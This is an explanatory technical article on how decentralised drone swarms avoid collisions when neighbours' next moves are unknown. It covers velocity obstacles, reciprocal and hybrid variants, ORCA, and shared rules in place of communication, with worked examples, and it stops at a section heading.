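# Decentralised collision avoidance in drone swarms when other drones' next moves are unknown

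## What does a drone know when it chooses its next move?

A drone swarm is a group of uncrewed aircraft that carry out one task together. Most aircraft in the research literature are small quadrotors, which have four rotors and can hover or fly in any direction. *UAVs Meet LLMs* (2025), a survey of AI in uncrewed aircraft, lists surveillance of large areas, precision agriculture, and search and rescue as typical uses. A swarm can cover more ground than a single aircraft and can continue its task after losing a member.

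Drones in a swarm fly much closer together than other air traffic. Conventional aviation relies partly on having few aircraft in a large sky, but Phillips, Tran and Bradley (2026) point out in *Robust Safety Assurance for Robotic Swarms Using Decentralized Collision Verification* that a swarm can't rely on this, because its task may call for close formation. Each drone therefore has to keep clear of its neighbours throughout the flight. The drones often choose their moves at the same moment, each from what it can sense, so none of them can see what its neighbours are about to do. How much this matters depends on the data a drone's own computer holds when it chooses.

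### The decision cycle

Each drone repeatedly reads its sensors, computes an action and sends that action to its motors. Theorists of mobile robots call this loop the Look-Compute-Move cycle. *Beyond Pairwise Comparisons* (Naito, Ninomiya and Wada, 2025) defines Look as taking an instantaneous snapshot of where the other robots are, Compute as running a fixed algorithm on that snapshot to produce a destination, and Move as travelling there. In this theory, a robot stands still until its Move begins, but a quadrotor flying at 10 m/s keeps moving while its computer works, so it starts its next action away from where it took the snapshot.

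A drone's policy is the rule or program that turns what it observes into its next action. The policy can be a short formula, an optimisation problem that the computer solves again in every decision cycle, or a trained neural network. The action can be a velocity, an acceleration or a whole trajectory for the next few seconds. Cycle times vary. *Contingency Model-based Control (CMC) for Communicationless Cooperative Collision Avoidance in Robot Swarms* (Schildbach, 2025) simulates drones that decide every 0.2 s. The eight real quadrotors of Phillips and colleagues ran their collision check every 0.5 s on a Raspberry Pi, a cheap single-board computer, while a separate flight controller handled low-level control.

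### What neighbours can observe, and what they cannot

*Reciprocal n-body collision avoidance* (van den Berg, Guy and colleagues, 2011), which introduced the avoidance method ORCA, assumes that every robot can observe the others' positions, current velocities and sizes, but not their goals or preferred velocities. A robot's preferred velocity is the velocity it would take if no other robot were in the way, typically straight towards its goal at cruising speed.

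Suppose two drones fly north side by side at 5 m/s. The first has a goal further north, but the second is about to turn east towards a goal on the far side of the first. A snapshot of their positions, velocities and sizes would be the same if the second drone were going to keep flying north.

Even a neighbour's current position and velocity take work to estimate. Chen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Infra-Swarm*, gave each robot an infrared lamp and four cameras. The brightness of a neighbour's lamp in the image gives its distance, and the lamp's position in the image gives its direction. A filter combines successive readings to estimate relative position and velocity. The distance estimates were off by 2.8 cm on average. But the filter does not have the neighbour's control inputs, so it assumes constant velocity between readings and treats any acceleration as random noise. These were wheeled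 robots with a tracking range of about 10 m, and tracking fast drones outdoors is harder.

Besides its neighbours' preferred velocities and goals, a drone does not know their pending moves, which are the actions they are choosing, or have just chosen, that nobody else can yet observe. A goal usually stays the same for many cycles, so a drone might infer a neighbour's goal by watching it for a while, or the operator might load every drone's goal before take-off. But a neighbour chooses its pending move within the current cycle, based on its current sensor readings, which include the position of the drone trying to predict that move.

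A drone that knew its neighbour's goal and policy exactly could work out the neighbour's next move only if it also had the neighbour's observations, and in a swarm it generally does not. *Distributed Multi-Coverage for Robot Swarms* (2026) describes the usual restrictions: each robot detects things only within a sensing radius, exchanges data only with robots within a communication range, and has no global view of the swarm. Drone A may therefore detect B but not C, which B is about to dodge. Whether drones collide depends on the joint action, which is the combination of all the drones' actions in one cycle, and each drone controls only its own action.

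Whatever move a neighbour chooses, its position after a time *t* can differ by at most ½*at*² from where constant velocity would have taken it, where *a* is its maximum acceleration. Schildbach's simulated drones can accelerate at up to 3 m/s², so in one 0.2 s cycle a drone can deviate by up to 6 cm and change its velocity by up to 0.6 m/s in any direction. After a full second, the deviation can reach 1.5 m, which is more than the 1 m radius that Schildbach assigns to each drone. Constant velocity is therefore a good prediction of a neighbour's motion over one cycle but a poor one over five.

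### Who does the choosing

Central planning removes the problem of unknown next moves, because one machine collects the state and goal of every drone, chooses the joint action, and sends each drone its part. Schildbach sees the main advantage of this arrangement as the planner's ability to weigh the goals of individual drones against the goal of the swarm. According to Fraunhofer's *Innovation From Above* (2026), operators have generally run several drones at once this way until now, using mobile phone networks.

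In a decentralised swarm, each drone makes its own decisions but may still exchange messages with the others. In most designs that use messages, a drone broadcasts its planned trajectory and its neighbours plan around it. The neighbours learn its next move only when the message arrives. Kondo, Figueroa and colleagues (2023) argue in *Robust MADER* that sharing plans makes the whole team's paths more efficient, because drones without messages can plan only from their neighbours' past and present motion.

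Drones can also rely on their sensors alone, without exchanging messages. Instead of communicating, every drone follows a rule that the designers fix before flight. Schildbach compares this to road traffic, where drivers pass each other closely and at speed with hardly any communication because they all follow the same rules. The approach is more common on the ground than in the air, which Kondo and colleagues attribute to the difficulty of sensing other robots' states in three dimensions.

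### Why designers give up the central planner

The most obvious reason to give up a central planner, even though it removes the problem, is that it can fail. The planning machine has to keep running, and every drone has to be able to reach it, for as long as the swarm is in the air. A decentralised swarm need not have a single point of failure. It can still have one, though, because, as Kondo and colleagues note, drones can plan independently and still pass all their messages through one central network.

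Another reason is swarm size. *Asynchronous Spatial-Temporal Allocation for Trajectory Planning of Heterogeneous Multi-Agent Systems* (2023) calls central planning intractable for large swarms, because of the computing time and because robots can interact only over a limited range. Splitting the work between the drones eases the computing problem. Phillips and colleagues calculated that 3,968 drones could take part before checking everybody's broadcasts filled the 0.5 s period, but they stress that the radio network would become the bottleneck long before that. With the slower collision checks from their second round of flights, the same formula gives about 630 drones.

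The claim that decentralisation scales is true of computing but doubtful for messaging. Schildbach notes that decentralised planners that exchange messages send more of them than a central planner would, and so may scale poorly. Chen and colleagues explain that robots sharing a radio channel wait longer for their turn as their number grows, while robots using separate frequencies run out of spectrum. The case for sensing alone is stronger here, because one camera image can capture all the visible neighbours at once.

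A drone also can't count on its radio link. Messages arrive late or not at all, and an adversary can jam the channel or forge messages. Phillips and colleagues gave up on a centralised design because the light, low-power radios that a small drone can carry were too unreliable for it. Even in their decentralised version, a drone received on average only about 60% of the messages it should have. In Ukraine, jamming happens daily. Fink and Westlake (2026), in *NATO Drones*, report that drones running software from one company, Swarmer, have flown more than 100,000 combat missions there since April 2024, many of them under persistent electronic warfare. Fink and Westlake develop such systems themselves, and the number of missions doesn't measure how well the drones kept apart. But the jamming is a clear reason for a military buyer to want drones that can manage when the link drops.

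### When the choosing happens

Decentralised drones can choose their moves in step or each in its own time. In a synchronous swarm, all the drones begin a cycle together, and a drone that finishes early waits at what Kondo and colleagues call a "synchronization barrier" until the rest are ready. All the snapshots then show the same instant, and each pending move stays hidden for exactly one cycle. *Prioritized Planning Algorithms for Trajectory Coordination of Multiple Mobile Robots* (2014) gives the idle time as the reason to drop the barrier, since the faster robots could be resolving conflicts among themselves while they wait for the slowest.

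In an asynchronous swarm, each drone starts a new cycle whenever it is ready. Kondo and colleagues expect this to scale better than synchronous operation but to be more affected by late messages. Asynchrony also makes the snapshot harder to interpret, because one neighbour may have just begun a manoeuvre while another is halfway through computing one. *Ring Exploration with Oblivious Myopic Robots* (2012), a theoretical paper, explains that a robot can move based on an outdated view, since others may have moved while it was computing. A swarm can be asynchronous even when its clocks are accurate. Phillips and colleagues set every drone's clock by GPS, but the drones still did not necessarily start their computations at the same moment.

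Drones can avoid choosing simultaneously by planning in turn, with each drone treating the plans already announced as fixed. Many decentralised planners do this, but it requires the drones to exchange messages and wait for their turns. If each drone takes 50 ms to plan, the last of twenty waits almost a second.

In a theoretical study, Naito and colleagues found tasks in which perfect synchrony makes up for robots having neither a memory nor a coloured light that the others can see. However, their robots are points that may share a location, so the result concerns coordination in general and does not directly apply to avoiding collisions.

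### What a fraction of a second costs

Two drones that fly straight at each other at 10 m/s each close the gap between them at 20 m/s. The gap shrinks by 2 m in a cycle of 0.1 s and by 10 m in a delay of 0.5 s. These figures are realistic, since the drones that Phillips and colleagues flew had a top speed of 10 m/s, and a broadcast from one to another took 0.3 to 0.6 s on average. The infrared camera system that Chen and colleagues built has a tracking range of 10 m, so two drones using it would have half a second between detecting each other and colliding if they met head-on at that speed.

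The cycle itself also delays the drone's response. If a neighbour swerves just after a snapshot, the drone doesn't detect the change until the next one, and must then finish computing before it can respond. If computing fills most of a 0.1 s cycle, nearly two cycles pass before the drone reacts, and the gap shrinks by almost 4 m. The drone's information about its own position also goes out of date. The GPS receivers on Phillips and colleagues' quadrotors gave eight readings a second, so a drone at top speed covers 1.25 m between readings.

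A drone that has measured its neighbour's velocity can predict nearly all of those 10 m, except the part due to the neighbour's acceleration. But the drone still has less room to turn or brake, whether or not it predicted the movement.

### What a method can promise

Researchers compare avoidance methods largely by what they can prove about them. A safety guarantee is a proof that no collision will occur under certain assumptions, so its practical value depends on whether they hold in flight. Schildbach's proof, for example, requires identical drones that share a synchronised clock, measure one another without error and meet no outside disturbance such as wind.

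Guaranteeing safety for one cycle is not enough, because a safe move can leave a drone too close to its neighbour, and flying too fast, to avoid a collision in the next cycle. The drone also needs recursive feasibility, which means that if a safe move exists now, one will exist at every later step. The standard proof shows that the previous plan is still usable. *Distributed Motion Planning for Multi-Robot Systems under Topological Constraints* (2026) does this by dropping the part of that plan already flown and repeating the last element to fill the space at the end. The paper acknowledges that it is harder to prove that the robots will settle where they are supposed to.

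Recursive feasibility does not guarantee progress, because a drone that hovers in place forever can satisfy it. In a deadlock, drones stay safe but block one another and make no progress. *Deadlock Analysis and Resolution in Multi-Robot Systems (Extended Version)* (2019) gives the example of two robots that approach each other head-on and stop short of their goals until something intervenes. A small nudge can free them but does not guarantee that they won't get stuck again. Schildbach's simulated drones never collided but occasionally deadlocked. Symmetrical layouts make deadlock more likely, so Schildbach randomised the starting positions in one of the two test scenarios. A real quadrotor cannot stay deadlocked indefinitely, because hovering drains its battery.

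## Why can two moves that are each safe cause a collision?

A drone that can't see its neighbours' pending moves has to make an assumption about them, and the simplest is that each neighbour will keep its current velocity. The drone can then test its options one by one and pick a move that leads to no collision. But its neighbours run the same test at the same moment and may also change velocity, so the drones can end up making a combination of moves that none of them tested.

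### The velocity obstacle

Many avoidance methods run this test with a velocity obstacle, which is the set of relative velocities that would bring two drones into collision within a given time. Call the drones A and B. Let **p** be the position of B measured from A, **w** the velocity of A minus the velocity of B, *R* the sum of the two drones' radii, and *T* the time limit. Then

VO = { **w** : |**p** − *t***w**| < *R* for some *t* with 0 < *t* ≤ *T* }

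If neither drone changes velocity, **p** − *t***w** is B's position relative to A after *t* seconds, and the drones collide once they are less than *R* apart. Without the time limit, the relative velocities that lead to a collision form a cone whose edges just touch a circle of radius *R* around B. The time limit cuts off the tip of the cone, where the relative velocities are too slow to cause a collision before *T*. *The Hybrid Reciprocal Velocity Obstacle*, by Snape, van den Berg and colleagues, leaves out the time limit and uses A's own velocities for a given velocity of B, which shifts the cone by B's velocity.

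Suppose A flies east and B flies west, each at 5 m/s, with their centres 20 m apart. Each has a radius of 1 m, so *R* is 2 m. *T* is 5 s. A's velocity relative to B is 10 m/s, directly toward B, so the drones would touch after 1.8 s. If A keeps its forward speed, it has to add just over 1 m/s sideways to leave the velocity obstacle, which is enough to miss B if B holds its course.

### Why both drones swerve and then swerve back

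Fiorini and Shiller introduced velocity obstacles in 1998 for a robot moving among obstacles that do not react to it. *Reciprocal Velocity Obstacles for Real-Time Multi-Agent Navigation* (van den Berg, Lin and Manocha, 2008) proved that two robots can oscillate when each uses the method to avoid the other.

Let A's velocity be **u** and B's be **v**, and suppose **u** − **v** lies inside the velocity obstacle. A looks for a new velocity **u′** that makes **u′** − **v** safe. At the same moment, B looks for a new velocity **v′** that makes **u** − **v′** safe, and both drones switch to their new velocities.

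In the next cycle, A checks whether it can return to **u**, which it prefers because it leads straight to its goal. B now flies at **v′**, so A tests **u** − **v′**. B made this combination safe one cycle earlier, so A finds its old course clear. B likewise tests **u′** − **v**, which A made safe, and finds its own old course clear. Both drones return to their old velocities, so their relative velocity is **u** − **v** again and they are back on a collision course.

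| Cycle | A tests | B tests | What the drones fly |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A swerves, B goes straight | A goes straight, B swerves | Both swerve |
| 2 | A goes straight, B swerves | A swerves, B goes straight | Both go straight |

All four tests give the right answer, but neither drone ever tests the combination that the two of them then fly.

The proof treats the drones' positions as fixed. In flight, each swerve moves them a little further apart sideways, so the oscillation need not end in a collision. In the head-on example, with a cycle of 0.2 s and drones that could change velocity instantly, five swerves would give 2.01 m of sideways separation by the time the drones drew level, 1 cm more than they need. They would have changed velocity ten times in two seconds. Real drones might not manage this, because a change of 0.6 m/s per cycle, the limit for Schildbach's drones, is too small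 to complete the swerve.

The effect is easy to see in Van den Berg and colleagues' simulation of 12 discs spaced evenly around a circle, each heading for the opposite point. The discs followed chaotic, oscillating paths when they used velocity obstacles. The paths became smooth with reciprocal velocity obstacles, in which each disc makes half of the correction and relies on the other disc to make the rest.

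Planners that don't use the cone can produce the same oscillation. The planner in *NH-TTC* (Davis, Karamouzas and Guy, 2019) searches a robot's possible controls for the one that minimises a cost function. When two simulated robots each took full responsibility for avoiding the other, they alternated between dodging and heading for their goals until they had passed. Moving each robot's control only halfway towards the new best value smoothed the paths. The robots therefore oscillate because each corrects the whole error as if the other would do nothing.

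### The reciprocal dance

The oscillation can occur even when the drones agree from the start about which side to pass on. In a reciprocal dance, they disagree about the side, like two people who meet in a corridor and keep stepping to the same side.

Suppose A swerves to its left and B to its right. Since they face each other, both move north. Each adds 1 m/s in the same direction, so their relative velocity doesn't change and they are still on a collision course. If both then correct to the south, the same thing happens again. As long as they keep their forward speeds and make the same sideways moves, they gain no sideways separation and collide after 1.8 s. Identical software can cause this if it breaks ties by turning north, because both drones then move to the same side of the line between them. Breaking ties by turning left would send them to opposite sides.

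Even if each robot makes only half the correction, two robots can still get caught in a "reciprocal dance", where they repeatedly fail to agree on which side to pass. Two robots using reciprocal velocity obstacles do agree on a side if each picks the safe velocity closest to its current one. But Snape and colleagues explain that robots usually pick the safe velocity closest to their preferred one, because they need to make progress towards their goals. A third robot may also block the side that the first two would have agreed on. Either can stop the pair from agreeing, and Snape and colleagues show that in extreme cases the dance can continue forever.

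### The condition for safe independent choices

In both cases, each drone tests only its own part of the joint action. Let *S* be the set of safe joint actions, and let *P* and *Q* be the sets of actions that A and B permit themselves. Neither drone can see the other's pending move, so any action in *P* may coincide with any action in *Q*. The drones are guaranteed to be safe only if every such combination is in *S*:

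*P* × *Q* ⊆ *S*

The same condition holds for larger swarms, with one set for each drone. *Contract-Based Compositional Shielding for Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Adalat, Hamel-De le Court and Belardinelli, 2026) calls such a product of individual sets a "local action rectangle". *Shield Decentralization for Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Melcer, Amato and Tripakis) splits a shield, a check that blocks unsafe actions, into a separate check for each agent.

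Adalat and colleagues illustrate the condition with two agents that each choose 0 or 1, where only the pair (1,1) is unsafe. If each agent allows itself only choices that are safe whatever the other does, both must rule out 1. Both then choose 0, even if (1,0) would be best for the team. If the second agent commits to always choosing 0, the first can safely choose 1.

In the airborne road network of *Short-Term Guidance Algorithm on a Drone Road System* (2025), two lane changes that are each safe alone may cause a collision if both drones enter the same lane at once. If each drone treats the other as a risk, both calculate the same cost and neither moves. The paper breaks the tie by giving priority to the drone ahead.

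The drones also have to agree on which sets to use. In the example with 0 and 1, it is safe to give the first agent both options and the second only 0, or the reverse. But if each agent assumes it is the one with both options, (1,1) becomes possible again. Similarly, two drones can pass safely if both go left or both go right, but not if one goes left and the other goes right.

A swarm can also apply the condition to positions. In *Decentralised Drone Swarm Formation under Silent Failures with ACO Pheromone Claims* (Horaira, 2026), each drone works out the line midway between itself and each nearby drone. Its next position must be on its own side of each line, set back by at least its radius plus an allowance for errors in its motion. Any position A may choose is then far enough from any position B may choose, so they can safely choose at the same moment. The guarantee holds only while every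 drone has a permitted position left, and in a dense jam some may not. Drones overlapped in 5 of 21,088 simulated runs.

### What it costs not to see the other's choice

For example, drones A and B face each other on a line, with a spare gap of 6 m beyond the minimum distance they must keep. Each chooses a speed of up to 3 m/s towards the other and holds it for 2 s. If A flies at *x* m/s and B at *y* m/s, the spare gap shrinks by 2(*x* + *y*) metres, so they are safe exactly when *x* + *y* ≤ 3.

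Suppose drones A and B are both hovering, with 6 m available between them, when they choose their moves. Each detects a stationary neighbour and calculates that flying towards it at 3 m/s for 2 s would use up exactly 6 m, so each judges the move safe. When both move, they close at 6 m/s and use up the gap in one second.

The diagram shows the possible choices in steps of 0.5 m/s. The safe combinations, marked #, o and P, form a triangle. The points marked # form the square in which both drones fly at 1.5 m/s or less. Dots mark unsafe combinations.

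```
Speed of B (m/s)

3.0 |  o   .   .   .   .   .   .
2.5 |  o   o   .   .   .   .   .
2.0 |  o   o   o   .   .   .   .
1.5 |  #   #   #   #   .   .   .
1.0 |  #   #   #   #   o   .   .
0.5 |  #   #   #   #   o   P   .
0.0 |  #   #   #   #   o   o   o
    +-----------------------------
      0.0 0.5 1.0 1.5 2.0 2.5 3.0   Speed of A (m/s)
```

The safe combinations of speeds form a triangle with an area of ½ × 3 × 3 = 4.5. If the drones choose independently, A needs a speed limit *m* and B a speed limit *n*, so the permitted combinations form a rectangle. The whole rectangle is safe only if its outer corner, where both drones fly at their limits, is safe, so *m* + *n* can be at most 3. The rectangle's area is then at most *m*(3 − *m*), which is largest when *m* is 1.5 and the rectangle is a square with an area of 2.25. Choosing independently therefore rules out at least half of the safe combinations.

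The two drones can still close at 3 m/s, the most the gap allows, if each flies at 1.5 m/s. But they can no longer divide that speed according to need. If A is in a hurry and B is not, the best choice might be 2.5 m/s for A and 0.5 m/s for B. That point, marked P in the diagram, lies outside the square.

### Four remedies

The drones can keep their choices inside the triangle in four ways.

Each drone can assume that the other will fly as fast as it can. B might fly at 3 m/s, so A has to stop, and B has to stop for the same reason. The drones don't need to agree on anything, but each needs a correct limit on what the other can do. With a tighter limit, they give up much less speed. If neither drone could exceed 2 m/s, each could safely fly at 1 m/s, and if the limit were 1.5 m/s, each could fly at full speed.

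They can follow a shared rule that fixes the rectangle before flight, such as the equal split of 1.5 m/s each. Shoham and Tennenholtz (1995) studied such rules for mobile robots in *On social laws for artificial agent societies*, calling them social laws. A rule can also set which side to pass on, as "keep right" does on a road. But each drone's safety then depends on the other following the rule. If A flies at 1.5 m/s and B ignores the rule and flies at 3 m/s, they close the gap in 1.3 s.

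The drones can communicate. Once B knows A's choice, they can use any point in the triangle, such as 2.5 m/s for A and 0.5 m/s for B, instead of staying within a rectangle. But B must receive the message before A acts on the plan. If B misses it and flies at 1.5 m/s while A flies at 2.5 m/s, they close the gap in 1.5 s.

Instead of exchanging messages, drones can predict each other's moves. If A expects B to fly at 0.5 m/s, it can choose 2.5 m/s, but a wrong prediction has the same result as a lost message. A prediction can support a safety guarantee only if its error has a known limit. If A knew that its prediction was at most 1 m/s too low, it would have to plan for B flying at 1.5 m/s and slow to 1.5 m/s itself.

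### Why deeper guessing need not converge

A drone might try to improve its prediction by working out what its neighbour expects it to do. *Recursive Probabilistic Velocity Obstacles for Reflective Navigation* (Kluge and Prassler, 2006) takes this approach by assuming that moving obstacles make decisions much as the robot does. An earlier thesis, *Motion Coordination for a Mobile Robot in Dynamic Environments* (Kluge, 2004), defines the method by depth of reasoning. A robot at depth 0 ignores the moving obstacles around it. At depth 1 it assumes that they will keep their observed velocities, as in the ordinary velocity obstacle test. At depth 2 it assumes that they are reasoning at depth 1, and so on.

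Suppose the two drones on the line are now both flying at 3 m/s with 6 m of spare gap, and each flies as fast as its prediction allows. At depth 1, a drone expects the other to continue at 3 m/s, so it stops. At depth 2, it expects the other to stop, so it flies at 3 m/s. At depth 3, it stops again. Each answer is 3 minus the previous one, so the sequence keeps alternating between 3 and 0 at every further depth. A speed of 1.5 m/s would be consistent, since 3 − 1.5 = 1.5, but the sequence never gets closer to it.

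Kluge describes the same pattern for two robots meeting head-on. If both swerve at one depth of reasoning, neither swerves at the next, and both swerve again at the one after. Two drones running identical software reason at the same depth, so each wrongly assumes the other reasons one level less deeply. On the line, both drones fly at 3 m/s if the depth is even and stop if it is odd.

A drone predicts its neighbour's move correctly if it reasons exactly one level deeper than the neighbour. In Kluge's simulations, when a robot at depth 2 met a robot at depth 1, the deeper reasoner kept a straighter course and the other gave way. When a fast robot came up behind a slower one and both reasoned at depth 2, neither considered swerving, and the slower one sped up to avoid a collision. Somebody would therefore have to assign the drones different depths beforehand, which is itself a shared rule.

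Whether the guesses converge depends on how strongly each drone reacts. On the line, a drone slows by 1 m/s for every 1 m/s it expects from the other, so an error in one guess carries over in full to the next. If it slowed by only half as much, it would fly at 2.25 − 0.5*y*, where *y* is the speed it expects from the other. Starting from 3 m/s, the guesses would then be 0.75, 1.875, 1.31 and so on towards 1.5. But two drones that stopped at depth 2 would each fly at 1.875 m/s and close at 3.75 m/s, which is still too fast.

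With the halving that Davis and colleagues used, drones reach 1.5 m/s in one step. A drone flying at 3 m/s that predicts the other will do the same calculates that it should stop, but makes only half that change and slows to 1.5 m/s. A hovering drone that predicts the other will keep hovering calculates that it could fly at 3 m/s, and half that change also brings it to 1.5 m/s. This is safe only if both drones do it. If A slows to 1.5 m/s and B continues at 3 m/s, they are still closing at 4.5 m/s.

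## How can shared rules replace communication?

A shared rule, set before take-off, can commit each drone to making half of the correction needed to avoid a collision. Neither drone could tell from a snapshot that the other would do this, but with the rule in place, each only has to work out its own half from what it senses.

In an example encounter, drone A starts at (0, 0) m and flies east with velocity (2, 0) m/s, while drone B starts at (10, 0.2) m and flies west with velocity (−2, 0) m/s. Each has a radius of 0.5 m, so their centres must stay at least 1 m apart. If both hold their velocities, their centres are on course to pass only 0.2 m apart, so the drones collide after about 2.3 s.

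### Each drone makes half the correction

The rule that van den Berg and colleagues proposed in 2008 is to find a velocity that would avoid the neighbour if the neighbour held its course, and then fly the average of that velocity and the current one. Let **a** and **b** be the current velocities of A and B, and **a′** and **b′** their new ones. The reciprocal velocity obstacle is the set of new velocities that the rule forbids to A:

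RVO = { **a′** : 2**a′** − **a** − **b** ∈ VO }

This is the same cone as before, but its tip now lies at the average of the two drones' velocities.

To see why the rule is safe, suppose A finds a velocity **x** that would take it past B on the right if B kept flying at **b**. B finds a velocity **y** that would take it past A on the right if A kept flying at **a**. They then fly **a′** = ½(**a** + **x**) and **b′** = ½(**b** + **y**), so their new relative velocity is

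**a′** − **b′** = ½[(**x** − **b**) + (**a** − **y**)]

Both terms in the square brackets are relative velocities at which the drones pass on the right. Such velocities fill a half-plane, so the average of the two terms is also in it. The drones therefore pass on the right, although neither knew what the other would choose.

The rule also stops the oscillation that ordinary velocity obstacles cause. If A adds a change to its velocity and B subtracts the same change, their average velocity stays the same, so the forbidden cone doesn't move. A's old velocity is still inside the cone in the next cycle, so A can't return to it.

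The two drones need not share the correction equally. A heavy drone could make 20% of it and a light one 80%, as long as the shares add up to 100% and both drones use the same split.

### Both drones have to pass on the same side

The proof fails if **x** passes on the right and **y** on the left, because the average of the two can fall inside the cone. In the example, B is slightly north of A's path, so the smaller correction takes A south and B north. But suppose A's goal is slightly to the north, so its preferred velocity is (2, 0.15). The nearest velocity outside its reciprocal velocity obstacle is now (1.99, 0.24), on the north side. B's preferred velocity is straight ahead, and its smallest correction also takes it north, to (−1.99, 0.16). Both drones have followed the rule, but their centres would now pass less than 1 cm apart, compared with 20 cm if neither had changed velocity.

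A goes to the wrong side here if its preferred velocity has a northward component above 0.04 m/s, because A picks the permitted velocity closest to its preferred velocity, not its current one. Snape and colleagues, including two of the method's three inventors, later wrote that the reciprocal velocity obstacle was limited to two robots and frequently led to reciprocal dances.

### The hybrid version penalises the wrong side

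The hybrid reciprocal velocity obstacle moves one edge of the cone. A drone checks which side of the cone's centre line its current velocity lies on, and treats that as the correct side to pass. By symmetry, its neighbour chooses the matching side. The edge on the correct side stays where it was, so a drone passing there needs to make only half the correction. On the wrong side, Snape and colleagues substitute the edge of the ordinary velocity obstacle, so a drone passing there must make the whole correction itself.

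In the example, this means that A picks the wrong side once its northward preference reaches 0.16 m/s, instead of 0.04 m/s. At 0.15 m/s, A now turns south and the drones clear each other, but at 0.3 m/s it still turns north. Snape and colleagues accept that robots can pick the wrong side, but argue that this doesn't last because they can change to the correct side in a later cycle.

Five small wheeled robots crossed a circle at the same time in a test of the three kinds of velocity obstacle. An overhead camera located the robots, but a separate program for each robot chose its velocity without exchanging data with the others. With ordinary velocity obstacles, the robots oscillated. With reciprocal ones, they at first kept switching which side to pass on, then drove smoothly. The hybrid version gave smooth paths throughout. However, *3-D Reciprocal Collision Avoidance on Physical Quadrotor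 Helicopters with On-Board Sensing* (Conroy, Bareiss and colleagues, 2014) points out that the hybrid version has no formal guarantee of avoiding collisions.

### ORCA takes away the choice of side

Optimal reciprocal collision avoidance (ORCA) gives each drone one straight boundary per neighbour, so the drone never has to choose between the two sides of a cone. The calculation has four steps.

First, the drone finds **u**, the smallest change to the relative velocity that would take it to the edge of the velocity obstacle. In the example, the relative velocity **w** = **a** − **b** is (4, 0), or 4 m/s due east. Seen from A, B is 10.002 m away, 1.15° north of due east. The half-angle of the cone is arcsin(1/10.002), or 5.74°, so its southern edge points 4.59° south of east. **w** is therefore 4 × sin 4.59° = 0.32 m/s from the southern edge, and it is 0.48 m/s from the northern edge. The 5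 s time window cuts off the tip of the cone below 1.8 m/s, which makes no difference at 4 m/s. So **u** is about 0.32 m/s long and points almost due south.

Second, the drone turns half of **u** into a limit on its own velocity. Let **n** be the direction at right angles to the cone's edge, pointing out of the cone. The limits are

A: (**a′** − **a** − ½**u**) · **n** ≥ 0

B: (**b′** − **b** + ½**u**) · **n** ≤ 0

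Each limit permits a half-plane of velocities. If A keeps its forward speed of 2 m/s, it has to move south at 0.16 m/s or more, and B has to move north at 0.16 m/s or more.

Third, the drone repeats this for every neighbour and keeps only the velocities that lie in all the half-planes and below its top speed.

Last, it picks the velocity in that region that is closest to its preferred one. Since every boundary between drones is a straight line, this is close to a linear program, a standard kind of optimisation problem that computers solve very quickly. (Strictly, the distance to the preferred velocity is quadratic and the limit on speed is a circle.)

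If both drones' preferred velocities are straight ahead, A changes its velocity to (1.99, −0.16) and B to (−1.99, 0.16). Their relative velocity is then (3.97, −0.32). After 2.5 s, B is 0.08 m ahead of A and 1.00 m to its north. This is their closest approach, with 1.00 m between their centres, so they just clear each other.

### Why the guarantee holds although neither sees the other's choice

Subtracting B's limit from A's gives

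((**a′** − **b′**) − (**w** + **u**)) · **n** ≥ 0

The point **w** + **u** is the closest point to **w** on the edge of the velocity obstacle. The inequality puts the new relative velocity on the outer side of the line tangent to the obstacle at that point. The obstacle is convex, so it lies entirely on the inner side. Every velocity A may choose is therefore safe with every velocity B may choose. This satisfies the condition *P* × *Q* ⊆ *S* for safe independent choices, where *P* and *Q* are the two half-planes.

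A's limit doesn't depend on **b′**, nor B's on **a′**. Each drone can calculate its own limit from the current positions, velocities and radii, which both can measure. B's calculation is the mirror image of A's and gives −**u**, so the two halves of the avoidance manoeuvre fit together without the drones exchanging messages.

The drones also need limits when they are not on a collision course. In that case, **u** points from the relative velocity towards the obstacle, and each drone may use up to half of the remaining margin. Without these limits, two drones that are currently safe could both turn in the same cycle and end up on a collision course.

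The table shows how close the two drones' centres come if A prefers to go northward, B prefers to go straight on, and both keep the velocities they choose. The centres must stay at least 1.00 m apart.

| A's preferred velocity | Reciprocal | Hybrid | ORCA |
|---|---|---|---|
| (2, 0.15) m/s | 0.00 m | 1.00 m | 1.00 m |
| (2, 0.30) m/s | 0.15 m | 0.61 m | 1.00 m |

However, ORCA forbids some safe moves. For example, it does not let drone A pass to the north, even if A would make the whole correction itself.

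### When a third drone is in the way

A third drone can make these limits much more restrictive. Suppose drone C flies beside A, 1.3 m to the south and at the same velocity. The gap between them can shrink by only 0.3 m over 5 s, so each may drift towards the other at no more than 0.03 m/s. But B's half-plane requires A to move south at 8% of its forward speed. A can satisfy both limits only by cutting its forward speed from 2 m/s to 0.37 m/s. C could easily have moved aside, but its own half-planes don't require it to.

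In three dimensions, the half-planes become half-spaces. A can now climb, but the closest edge of the velocity obstacle is still to the south, so A has to move south at 8% of its forward speed however fast it climbs.

With more neighbours, the half-planes may have no velocity in common. Suppose four drones close in on a hovering one from the north, east, south and west at equal distances and speeds, each slightly off-centre, so that the hovering drone should step to its own right as it faces each of them. The four half-planes then require it to move east, south, west and north at once. The published ORCA algorithm loosens all the limits equally, by as little as possible, until one velocity fits, but avoiding collisions is then no longer guaranteed. The hybrid method has the same difficulty, and Snape and colleagues respond by dropping the farthest neighbour and recalculating. In their simulations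 of robots crossing a circle of fixed size, they counted no collisions with 10 robots, 0.18 per time step with 100, and 15 per time step with 1,000.

ORCA can ensure that a drone always has a permitted velocity if every drone calculates **u** as though all the drones were hovering, with a reference velocity of zero instead of the current velocity. Two hovering drones that don't overlap are not on a collision course, so every half-plane contains the velocity zero, and a drone can always stop.

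But the limits now depend only on where the drones are, which avoids the risk of a collision in a crowd but leads to slow flight and deadlock. A and B have 9 m between their edges and a window of 5 s, so each may approach the other at no more than 0.9 m/s. A has to slow by more than half, although a sidestep of 0.16 m/s would have been enough. The permitted speed falls as the gap shrinks, so if the drones meet exactly head-on, the gap falls to 3.3 m after 5 s and 1.2 m after 10 s, and they never get past each other.

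Designers therefore often keep the current velocity as the reference and accept that the guarantee may fail in a crowd. In *Motion Planning in Dynamic Environments*, a survey of 138 works, Shen, Ou and colleagues (2026) similarly find that velocity obstacle methods in general work well in structured or moderately busy surroundings but may perform worse in crowds unless designers combine them with other planners.

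### What the proof assumes

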